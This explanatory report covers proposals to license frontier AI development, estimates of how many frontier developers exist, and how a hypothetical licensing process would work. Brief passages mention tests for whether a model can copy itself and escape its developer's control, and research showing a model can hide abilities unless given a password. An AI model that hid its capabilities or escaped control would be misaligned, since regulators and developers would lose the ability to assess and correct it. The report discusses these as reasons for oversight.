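# Licensing frontier AI development: the proposals and their effect on the number of developers

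## What a license is and how frontier developers are counted

A frontier AI license would be government permission to train or release the most capable AI models, and doing either without one would be illegal. The head of OpenAI, two US senators and several researchers proposed such licenses in 2023. Under a standards-based license, the government grants a license to every applicant who meets published conditions, without limiting the number. But some would-be developers may lack the money or time to meet those conditions. Licensing could reduce the number of companies at the frontier, or it could only make entry more expensive for the same companies.

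The effect of licensing on the number of frontier developers depends on what kind of permission the government requires and how many such developers there are to begin with. Defensible counts for late 2026 range from three to more than a dozen.

### Registration, filing, license and cap

Under registration, a company tells the government that it exists and what it is training. The government can punish a company that fails to report, but it cannot decide whether the training goes ahead. Licensing adds the power to refuse permission and to revoke it later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors came from AI companies, universities and think tanks, treats the two separately. It proposes registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and presents licensing as one of several ways to make companies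 follow safety standards, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisor with power to penalize violations.

China's filing procedure (*bei'an*) falls between registration and a license because the authorities must assess and list a generative AI service before the public can use it. Some US proposals would instead give an authority blocking power, which means a release is lawful by default but the authority can stop or reverse it.

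A cap differs from all of these because it fixes the number of licenses. Driver's licenses have no cap, since everyone who passes the test gets one. New York caps its taxi medallions, so a competent driver may have to buy or rent one from an existing holder. When more companies qualify than there are places, a cap reduces their number by design. A standards-based license can do so only indirectly, by setting conditions that some companies fail or decide are not worth meeting.

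The government must also decide what to license. It could license the company, much as it licenses banks and insurers, and examine the whole organization. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI rules in general should apply to large developers rather than to particular models or uses. Such rules could cover matters beyond the models themselves, such as how a company guards its algorithmic secrets or watches for sabotage by its own staff. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, so their argument is not a case for licensing.

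A development license would instead cover a single training run. The regulator would have to decide before the model exists, based on the developer's plans, its security and the amount of computing it intends to use. A deployment license comes after training, when the regulator can test the finished model. By then the developer has paid for the run, and the model could be stolen. Anderljung and colleagues suggest licensing deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier models, partly because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Each company would need a company license only once, perhaps with renewals. Incumbents and entrants would both need the other kinds of license for every new model.

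### Frontier models, frontier developers and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so the standard rises as models improve. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when it came out in March 2023, but a model that capable would no longer count as one. GPT-4 scores about 126 on an index from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmark results into one measure of capability. By September 2026 the top score was 166, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

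Other definitions are in use. Anderljung and colleagues count a highly capable model as frontier if it *could* have abilities that pose severe risks to public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They concede that this is too imprecise to write into law. In its database of models, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out. That works for tracking trends, but not for measuring how licensing affects the number of developers, because five models can belong to at most five companies with or without a license.

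A frontier developer is an organization that trains frontier models itself. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model is not one, however large its business. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier AI, similarly applies to whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a high-compute model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb multiplies three numbers: the model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the tokens of training data (words or pieces of words), and six. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

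6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Most leading developers no longer publish these inputs. Without them, Epoch AI estimates compute from the number of chips and the length of the training run or, if those are unknown, from benchmark scores. When it tested the benchmark method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Regulators like compute as a measure because a developer can forecast it before training starts and because, as Epoch AI notes, it tracks capability fairly well. But it is not obvious what to include in the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, or a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. It is also unclear whether all later use of a model that keeps learning after release counts as training. The answers determine whether some models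 exceed a compute threshold.

### How many there are

The strictest count includes only the leading companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (August 2026) gives the same three a clear lead. The count for 2023 is one or two, based on Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), which reports that one or two labs at a time led its index for most of the period since late 2022.

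None of the three is Chinese. According to Epoch AI, every model to reach the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States.

Even this short list depends partly on who has released a model recently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ranked Google seventh among the labs in early September 2026, behind Meta, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai. Google returned to the top group only with its Gemini 4 models that autumn.

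Counting by compute gives a longer list. Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, in a search that ended in mid-2025. The models from 2023 came from three developers: OpenAI (GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), Inflection (Inflection-2) and Google (Gemini 1.0 Ultra). The full list has twelve developers. Seven are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now Z.ai), and the others are France's Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Adding Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, makes Alibaba the thirteenth, though Epoch AI marks the model's compute estimate as speculative. The count for late 2026 is at least thirteen. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not rule out.

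At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the level in SB 53, the 2023 count drops to zero. The first model that Epoch AI puts above this threshold is xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably followed within months, though that estimate is speculative too. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but did not say how many companies would have made them.

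The compute list includes the oil company Aramco but not Moonshot or DeepSeek, even though they make some of China's best-known models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the lower threshold. Moonshot's later and stronger K3 may have crossed it. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released about six months earlier and used roughly eleven times the compute. Companies also never leave the list, even if they train one large model and then stop.

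The remaining measure is how many months a company is behind the best model. A company counts as within six months of the frontier if its best model scores at least as high as the best model anyone had six months earlier. In Epoch AI's scores up to May 2026, the top score six months earlier was 153.5, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had models above that by May, and no Chinese company in the scores did. With a nine-month window, the threshold falls to 150, GPT-5's score. Moonshot and Alibaba then pass, and Z.ai misses by less than a tenth of a point, far inside the margin of error. Extending the window by three months therefore raises the count from four to six or seven.

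In early June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-July, six labs did, including the Chinese labs Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot's K3 scored 57, which appears to be higher than any model released before June 9. On that index, Moonshot was about five weeks behind. Other estimates of the Chinese lag are much longer. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months in November 2026. One strong launch on one index is weaker evidence than a three-year average, but the average could be out of date.

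A reasonable count for late 2026 is therefore five to seven companies within about six months of the best model: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, plus Moonshot and Z.ai if the shorter estimate of their lag is right. Alibaba and DeepSeek come next. On a harder version of the Artificial Analysis index in September, Alibaba's best model scored 40 and DeepSeek's scored 36, against 53 for the leaders.

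There are too few scores from 2023 to count frontier developers the same way. GPT-4 had little competition until Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra that December, so a fair guess is that one to three companies were at the frontier, probably all American.

| Who counts as a frontier developer | 2023 | Late 2026 | Chinese companies in the 2026 count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the lead | 1 or 2 | 3 | 0 |
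| Any company that has trained a model with 10^25 FLOP or more | 3 | at least 13 | at least 4 |
| Any company that has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or more | 0 | at least 2 | none confirmed |
| Companies within about six months of the best model | 1 to 3 (rough estimate) | 5 to 7 | 0 to 2 |

Some counts are looser. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025 that the United States alone had five to ten frontier firms. Gul finds dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. Most of these companies would fail a six-month test, but new frontier developers could come from among them.

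Distance in months is the most useful of these measures for judging a license. Only a few companies can lead at a time, so licensing could stop several challengers without changing the number of leaders. The compute count would miss their departure. If licensing reduces the number of developers, the loss should appear first among companies a few months behind.

### Why the number matters

Some people want fewer developers because they worry about racing. A company that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to cut its own safety testing short, and it faces that pressure more often when it has more close rivals. Leads can shrink quickly. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities; ten weeks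 later Moonshot had a model that rivaled the American leaders on key benchmarks. A small group is also easier to oversee, which matters a lot because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, the government is short of technical expertise.

Others want more developers because they favor competition and distrust concentrated power. Artificial Analysis found that the price of near-frontier capability fell by a factor of two to three when four labs launched models within eight days in July 2026. Gul adds that a country with many capable companies has no single point of failure. When there are only a few companies, a small group of executives decides who can use the most powerful systems and on what terms, and a government that wants that control for itself has fewer companies to pressure. The Center for American Progress fears that a president with a say over each release could hold back one company's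 model and let a competitor's through.

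## The licensing proposals of 2023

None of the main licensing proposals of 2023 would have capped the number of frontier developers. They came from OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, a retired psychology professor, Microsoft, a group of researchers and two US senators. All of them tied the license to safety conditions, but they differed on which models to cover. The senators would have licensed the developer of GPT-4, while Altman and the researchers had later and more powerful models in mind. Nobody settled on a threshold for requiring a license, and the standards a developer would have to meet were mostly still to be written.

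### Who proposed what

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known proposal before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities, so registration alone would have satisfied his suggestion.

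Altman went further in his spoken testimony. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were king or queen for a day. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He also wanted tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to the licensing of nuclear power plants and thought the prospect of losing the license would give companies a reason to behave. Altman agreed.

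Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the AI industry, also supported an agency, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration. Before releasing a system to about a hundred million people, a company would have to make a safety case, arguing to qualified outside reviewers that the benefits outweigh the harms. The agency would keep monitoring the product and could recall it. Marcus would not have regulated research. He also accepted releases to one million or ten million people, because they might reveal problems before those problems could affect everyone.

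The third witness, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, disagreed with both. IBM wanted "precision regulation", with rules for particular uses of AI and none for the technology itself. In her written testimony, she compared AI to a wrench, which can help build a desk or an airplane, and said the rules for airplanes are not mainly rules about wrenches. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so". She argued that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that Congress should not delay action on present harms. On whether AI tools should need a license, she said "some of them potentially, yes".

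Her objection was weaker than that exchange suggests. When Senator Cory Booker later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she said "absolutely". Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that rules about uses would be enough, because people can ask the same tool for a joke or for help with election fraud.

Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), which proposes different rules for applications, models and data centers. Existing law would cover most applications. Developers of "highly capable" models would need a license, preferably from a new agency, and the operators of the data centers behind those models would have obligations too. AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power grids, could run only in licensed data centers, where people would have a second way to intervene if the controls in the application failed.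 The operator rules would have applied to Microsoft itself, because OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it in Iowa. In a list of voluntary commitments that July, Microsoft (2023) again promised to support licensing, for both development and deployment.

The researchers' paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, also came out in July. Two of its six lead authors worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Anderljung and colleagues went into the most detail but were also the most hesitant. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules look inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The public seemed less hesitant. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites a survey from that April in which 70 percent of respondents supported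 requiring a regulator's approval in advance, up from 52 percent in a different poll in January 2022.

The last proposal came from Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman. They announced their framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington. The full text, in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, has five paragraphs, one on licensing and the others on liability, export controls, transparency and consumer protection. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, they would need programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance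 and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share enforcement with state attorneys general.

| Proposal | What triggers the duty | Who holds the license | Conditions | Who decides | How a license is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | Capabilities above a threshold, or training compute as a simpler substitute | The developer, though perhaps for each model separately | Passing tests for dangerous capabilities; independent audits | A new agency | The agency withdraws it |
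| Marcus, May | Release to a very large public, around 100 million people | The company releasing the product | A safety case that benefits outweigh harms | A new agency, with outside scientists | The agency recalls the product |
| Microsoft, May | Developing or deploying a "highly capable" model | The model's developer; separately, some data center operators | Testing and safety protocols before release | A new agency | No rule in the plan's outline |
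| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Potential for dangerous capabilities, with 10^26 FLOP as one possible test | Either the company or the particular activity | Risk assessment, outside scrutiny, security, monitoring after release | Left open | The developer stops meeting the standards |
| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Developing a model like GPT-4, or one for high-risk uses | The company | Programs for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting | An independent oversight body | Not stated |

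### Which models would have needed a license

Which companies would have needed a license in 2023 depended heavily on the trigger. Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4, which had been on the market for six months, as their example of a model whose developer would need one. Altman wanted licensing for the much more powerful systems that might come on the way to artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and had told Hirono that he did not mean existing models. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold, which would not have required any company to get a license that year because nobody had yet trained a model with that much compute.

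The senators' wording was broader and vaguer. A maker of facial recognition software would need a license even if its models were far from the frontier. For general-purpose models, the senators did not define "sophisticated", so a company whose model was somewhat weaker than GPT-4 could not have told from the framework whether it needed a license.

Altman tried to be more specific when Senator Jon Ossoff asked him to define what the law should cover. He said the easiest method would be a compute threshold, which the government would have to adjust as algorithms improved, but he preferred to list capabilities. His examples, which he offered as off-the-cuff opinions, were a model that can manipulate people's behavior or beliefs and one that can help create new biological agents.

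Capabilities are closer to what regulators worry about, but nobody can measure them before a model exists, so it is hard to use them to decide when a development license is required. Anderljung and colleagues therefore considered compute, and point out that a company that can afford an enormous training run can probably afford compliance too.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less effective over time. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so increasingly dangerous models fall below the threshold. One remedy would be to lower it by a formula linked to benchmark results. The threshold would then keep pace with the danger, but it would also cover companies with smaller budgets over time, weakening the assumption that anyone above it can afford to comply.

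Open-weight models leave a further gap, because someone could download a model from just below the threshold and train it until the total compute exceeded it. To close this gap, the paper suggests minimum requirements for openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, some rules would then apply from 10^25 or 10^24 FLOP, low enough to cover models already on the market.

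Another option in the paper is to exempt every model that regulators expect to perform worse than the best model already shown to be safe, rather than use a fixed number. The exemption would grow as regulators learned more. But a new model usually differs from the old one in many ways, and a better algorithm or dataset could make it riskier even with less compute. Regulators would need some of a company's most sensitive information to judge that.

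At the launch of Microsoft's plan, Smith said the new agency should define the class of powerful models, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*. In a later edition of the plan for India, the company offered its "specialised knowledge" to help set the threshold, The Northlines reports.

### What a developer would have had to show

Blumenthal and Hawley's proposal would have required developers to have a testing program, but it does not say that a model must pass the tests. Under a literal reading, a company could find something alarming in its tests and still meet the conditions for a license. Perhaps the senators also meant the oversight body to judge the results, but they left that for the bill.

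Altman wanted models to have to pass certain tests, such as one that checks whether a model can copy itself and escape its developer's control. He promised to send Kennedy a longer list of tests. Outside experts would confirm whether a model met the required scores. Marcus wanted companies to show that a product does more good than harm. That is harder than showing that it lacks a few specific dangers, and it gives reviewers far more room for judgment.

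The standards in *Frontier AI Regulation* come closest to a working procedure. A developer would test a model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what people intend, and outside experts would examine it as well. What happens next depends on the result:

- If severe risk is very unlikely, the developer can release the model without further restrictions under these rules.
- If the tests find no severe risk but leave real doubt, the developer limits who can get the model's weights and watches it closely, perhaps for 12 months.
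- If some uses are dangerous and others safe, the developer adds safeguards, such as checking customers' identities or banning certain applications.
- If the risk is severe and the developer cannot reduce it with enough confidence, it does not release the model, and it considers deleting it.

After release, the developer would repeat a lighter version of the assessment, for example every three months, and keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly.

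The development license would have separate conditions. Before a training run, a company might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, that it keeps a register of risks and safety incidents, and that it has assessed the risks of the planned run. Anderljung and colleagues admit that few industries need permission so early. They cite two precedents: experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and the US program for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which requires holders to register with the government and accept inspections. They also suggest that standards could forbid large jumps in training compute beyond the biggest model known to be safe. If this limit were based on each company's own models, it could greatly affect competition, because an entrant would have to approach the frontier in steps. If it were based on the biggest safe model anyone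 has trained, an entrant could start close to the leaders. The paper's wording points to the second reading.

All of this depended on tests for dangerous capabilities, which the paper describes as being at an early stage and too reliant on individual evaluators' judgment. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar point about the senators' framework, that the government must define the safety and harm it wants AI companies to attend to before it can license them. Until it does, a standards-based license would have no real standards, so the regulator could be as strict or lenient as it chose, and that choice would determine how many companies qualified.

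The proposals also contain little detail about losing a license. Altman would have let the agency withdraw a license, and Anderljung and colleagues would keep a deployment license in force only while the developer complies with the standards. Neither explains what would happen to customers who already depend on the model, or whether a company that loses permission for one model could still train another. They also left the steps of an application, from filing to appeal, for later.

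### Small companies, open-weight models and competition

Altman told the senators several times that he did not want to burden small companies. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He warned against a burden that "a company like us could handle, but a smaller one couldn't". Startups, independent researchers and open-source projects working below the threshold would have faced lighter rules. He also worried that regulation could slow American companies enough for China or another country to move ahead.

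This protects a startup only until it trains a model above the threshold. It then needs the same license as OpenAI, possibly with a fraction of the staff. Marcus raised this danger in his own answer to Welch, saying that the rules might achieve little for safety and "just keep out the little players" because only big companies can bear the cost. Blumenthal also said that rules can help large companies grow and shut out competitors. GeekWire pointed out that Microsoft already had nearly 350 people working on the governance of its technology. A separate dispute, over whether the companies that asked for licensing hoped to benefit in this way, grew sharper after Altman changed his position.

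Anderljung and colleagues listed concentration of power among licensed developers as a possible unintended effect and said that regulators should actively counter it. They suggested that the government could subsidize smaller organizations' compliance costs, watch licensed companies for abuse of market dominance, and support wide access to low-risk AI systems. Microsoft addressed competition more narrowly. It said that a license to host AI for critical infrastructure would not be reserved for giant cloud companies like itself, since a utility could build its own data center and qualify. That would help the utility but not a new developer of frontier models. Blumenthal and Hawley's text does not mention small companies.

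The proposals were harder on open-weight models than on small companies. Altman praised open-source work but placed it below the licensing threshold, so he did not explain how a company could openly release a model that needs a license. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, yet they would hold back the most dangerous models until developers can show that release is safe. Their requirement that a developer be able to withdraw a model quickly conflicts with open release, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, whom they quote, wanted a licensing system under which developers could not freely share models above a certain size and capability.

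Blumenthal and Hawley did not mention open-weight models, but they wanted export controls and other legal limits on the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. A company probably could not post its weights online under such a rule. A developer whose business depends on open release could therefore have met the safety conditions and still been unable to release its weights.

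No one quite wanted fewer developers, but Altman came closest. Booker asked him whether it was dangerous for only a few companies to be able to make the leading models. Altman saw "benefits and danger" in this. He said a few companies are easier to watch, but there must be enough of them to give consumers a choice. He expected the number to be small anyway because of the resources that training requires, and did not ask the agency to keep it small. Marcus was more worried, and described the risk of a "technocracy combined with oligarchy" in which a few companies shape what people believe.

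So all five proposals are closer to a driver's license than to a taxi medallion. Anderljung and colleagues say the government would grant a deployment license if the developer demonstrated compliance, but Altman's testimony and the senators' framework contain no such promise. An agency could have followed either and still turned down a company that met every published condition, for instance because it thought there were already enough frontier developers to supervise.

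### From the hearings to a bill

Hawley and Blumenthal, the senators who wrote the framework, initially had reservations about an agency. In May, the law firm Pillsbury counted Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the idea's supporters. Hawley said at the hearing that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and he proposed letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, was more worried about resources. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around 'em" if the agencies lacked money and scientific expertise.

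Their September text reflects both men's concerns. It combines the oversight body with a right for private individuals to sue, which was Hawley's idea, and sets strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to prevent regulatory capture. It does not specify a budget or how the body would hire people who understand frontier models.

Their subcommittee held two more hearings on AI rules that year. In July it heard from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei asked for a system of testing and auditing that powerful new models would have to pass before release. Russell wanted the government to be able to force systems that break the rules off the market. Both ideas involve a power to stop a release, which comes close to a deployment license. On September 12, four days after the framework came out, Smith returned to support licensing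 on Microsoft's behalf. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was more doubtful about national control and told the senators that no company or country controls a chokepoint in AI development. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, argued that transparency rules and ethical principles are half measures unless lawmakers also set firm limits on what companies may do.

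Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. The framework never became law, and AGORA still listed it as proposed a year after the announcement. When the two senators later introduced a bill on advanced AI, it called for mandatory testing instead of a license.

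## How a license application would proceed and where it could fail

Failing a license application after training is the biggest risk for a new company, because it has already paid for a model that the regulator can still bar anyone from using. Earlier failures mostly cause delay. A company that wants to publish its model's weights cannot meet some of the likely conditions, however much it spends.

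Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a much fuller design than the 2023 proposals, none of which described an application from start to finish. It is modeled on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. A hypothetical federal agency would approve each model before training and again before release, combining a development license with a deployment license. Anderljung and colleagues add conditions that such an agency might set, but do not put them in order. The steps below are Salvador's unless the text names another source or marks them as inferences. Neither work explains how a company could appeal or reapply.

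### From first notice to permission to train

Newco, a hypothetical new company, has raised enough money for one frontier training run and has never released a model. It first talks informally with the agency about its design and preferred release date, then reports how much compute it plans to use. If the figure is above 10^26 FLOP, Newco needs permission to train. The agency could also call in a model for review if it is slightly below the threshold or has an unusual design. The application cannot fail at this step, which costs Newco little.

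The agency next appoints a board of independent machine-learning experts, senior officials and any consultants they ask for. The board judges the application at every later stage. It also decides how closely to supervise the project, based partly on the applicant's maturity and experience with the process. Newco has neither, so it can probably expect closer supervision than an incumbent with the same plans.

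To get permission to train, Newco must submit:

- a full description of the model, its training data and the way it will reach users;
- a timetable for the run, with the compute for each part;
- predictions of the model's abilities at several points during training, with margins of error;
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the predicted one;
- proof that its data centers, staff accounts and code are secure against theft.

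The board would examine the predictions most closely. Newco can support them with scaling laws, which estimate a model's performance from its compute and data, and with results from earlier models. An incumbent has years of its own training runs to use as evidence, while Newco would have to rely on published research and small experiments. The agency may accept wide margins of error for very novel models, but Salvador does not extend this allowance to new companies. If the board cannot verify the reasoning, it will probably reject the application. Newco also has a reason to be accurate, since overestimating the model's performance means paying for security it does not need, and underestimating it may lead the board to interrupt the run.

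Security is mainly an expense for Newco, because the agency could certify data centers in advance and Newco could rent space in one. But the difficulty of meeting the security requirement depends heavily on which attackers the data center must keep out. Salvador cites RAND research suggesting that even large investments in security may not stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. If the agency required protection against them, perhaps no company, including the incumbents, could pass.

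A rejection at this stage should only delay Newco, since it can presumably correct its application and try again. But if its investors lose patience first, the rejection excludes it from frontier development. Still, rejection costs Newco the least at this stage because it has not yet paid for the run.

### Training while the agency writes the conditions

During training, Newco regularly tests saved copies of the unfinished model, and the agency inspects its work. If a result falls outside the predicted range, Newco must revise its later predictions and perhaps improve its security. Usually this only adds to Newco's expenses. In extreme cases, the board can delay the project by forcing a pause, for example if the model is already as good as the best in the world a third of the way through training. A company that has found an unexpectedly efficient way to train is the most likely to face a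 pause.

Meanwhile, the agency and Newco prepare for the decision on release. The agency writes the "certification basis", a list of requirements the finished model must meet, and Newco writes a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one. Salvador schedules this work during training to save time, but Newco then spends most of its money before it knows the final conditions.

Newco would know many of the requirements in advance, because the list would start from a standard federal code. The agency could then add special conditions for new features. The FAA added 32 for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft. If Newco's model could use the internet on its own, for example, the agency might require it to obey the instructions that websites post for automated visitors.

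### Permission to release

After training, Newco runs the planned experiments and submits the results as they arrive. Where no single test covers a requirement, it combines several kinds of evidence into a written argument. To check the evidence, the agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments and may run its own private tests. The board decides whether the evidence is enough.

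Salvador suggests keeping secret which experiments will be repeated, because companies have cheated regulators before. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI company might do something similar, since researchers have shown that a model can be made to reveal its abilities only when someone enters a password.

If the board is not satisfied, it can ask for more experiments, which delays Newco. It can also conclude that the model fails a requirement. Newco may then change the model, which means repeating a large share of the tests, or ask for a narrower release, perhaps to a few business customers instead of the public. A narrower release may be quicker, but might not earn back the cost of training.

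If none of this works, Newco cannot legally sell the model or use it for its own engineering work, although Salvador admits that secret use inside a company would be hard to detect. This failure would be expensive for an incumbent with other products, but Newco had money for only one run, so it would probably go out of business.

Anderljung and colleagues give an example for each of their four levels of risk. They see no severe risk in a chatbot that can answer some high-school biology questions. They are unsure about the risk from an assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas. An assistant that helps develop vaccines could also help someone design a pathogen that evades them, so its developer would have to add safeguards. They say nobody should release an assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture without help.

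They also want the agency to compare each model with what people can already do without it. This could help Newco, because a second model adds less risk if a licensed competitor already gives the public the same ability. A company a few months behind the leader might therefore have an easier case to make than the leader had.

### Monitoring, renewal and withdrawal

If Newco gets permission to release the model, it also receives a document that lists the permitted uses and the safeguards it must keep in place. Newco has to retest the model periodically with the latest methods for drawing out hidden abilities, report incidents, accept inspections and notify the agency before retraining the model to fix a safety problem. The agency judges whether Newco has complied.

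The permission does not expire. Salvador sees no need for regular renewal when the frontier moves so quickly. But Newco has to apply again for its next frontier model.

If Newco breaks the conditions, the agency can fine it, or suspend or revoke the permission. Revocation excludes the model from the market, and perhaps Newco too if it has no other product. Newco could also lose permission without doing anything wrong. Anderljung and colleagues point out that new prompting methods and tools can make a model more capable after its release, so a developer may have to add restrictions or withdraw it.

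### Who has to prove what

In most industries, a company can sell a product until somebody shows that it breaks the law. A license shifts the burden of proof to the company. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) describes a system in which an activity is unlawful until the company proves otherwise. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022), an earlier version of the argument, called this a "presumption of unlawfulness".

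The two law professors had in mind high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, not frontier models in particular. Developers would have to show that a system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The rules would apply first to the largest companies. The 2022 version would have extended them to smaller ones "only gradually (if at all)".

They give several reasons for the reversal. Regulators have less money than the companies they supervise and often cannot see inside an AI system. A company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. Some harms are too serious to compensate for afterwards. Even a successful late intervention can hurt people, as when Italy's data protection authority banned the companion chatbot Replika in 2023 and some users were distressed to lose it.

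The burden of proof matters most when tests cannot settle the question. Suppose that Newco's model may give dangerous help in at most one of every 1,000 attempts to obtain it. Testers make 300 attempts and get no dangerous answers. If the true rate is p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is

(1 − p)^n.

A model exactly at the limit, with p = 0.001, would pass 300 attempts 74 percent of the time, so the clean result is only weak evidence that Newco's model is below the limit. The model would stay on the market if the regulator had to prove a violation, but under a license Newco has to keep testing. After 3,000 clean attempts its case is much better, since a model at the limit would do that well only 5 percent of the time. A strict board could still object that real attackers will try things the testers did not think of.

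Long lists of requirements make the problem worse. Suppose there are 20 requirements, and the test for each wrongly fails a safe model 2 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a safe model has about a one-in-three chance of failing at least one test (1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33). Newco could retake a failed test, so most of these errors would only delay its license.

Aircraft makers can bear the burden of proof because their requirements are precise and their tests are good. An aircraft's emergency lights, for example, must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. When Salvador wrote in 2024, AI developers had no comparable requirements or tests. He wanted every requirement to have a test that reliably distinguishes models that meet it from those that don't. But he rated both writing a complete list of requirements and demonstrating that a model meets them as "deep" problems,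 meaning that licensing cannot succeed without much more work on them.

He rated the burden on small and new companies as "shallow", because the government could pay part of their costs from fees on the industry and give them extra help. This seems too optimistic. A subsidy can pay for 3,000 attempts instead of 300, but if nobody knows how to test for the danger, Newco still won't know what would satisfy the board. His rating for new companies holds only if the problems he calls "deep" are solved.

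The reversed burden is easiest to justify for catastrophic harms, where approving one dangerous model could do more damage than delaying many safe ones, and harder to justify for bias or misinformation. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can reduce bias and misinformation, and that licensing would damage this competition. His argument does not cover help with biological weapons, but it is a good reason to keep the list of requirements short, because each extra requirement gives Newco another chance to fail.

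### How a vague standard can limit numbers without a cap

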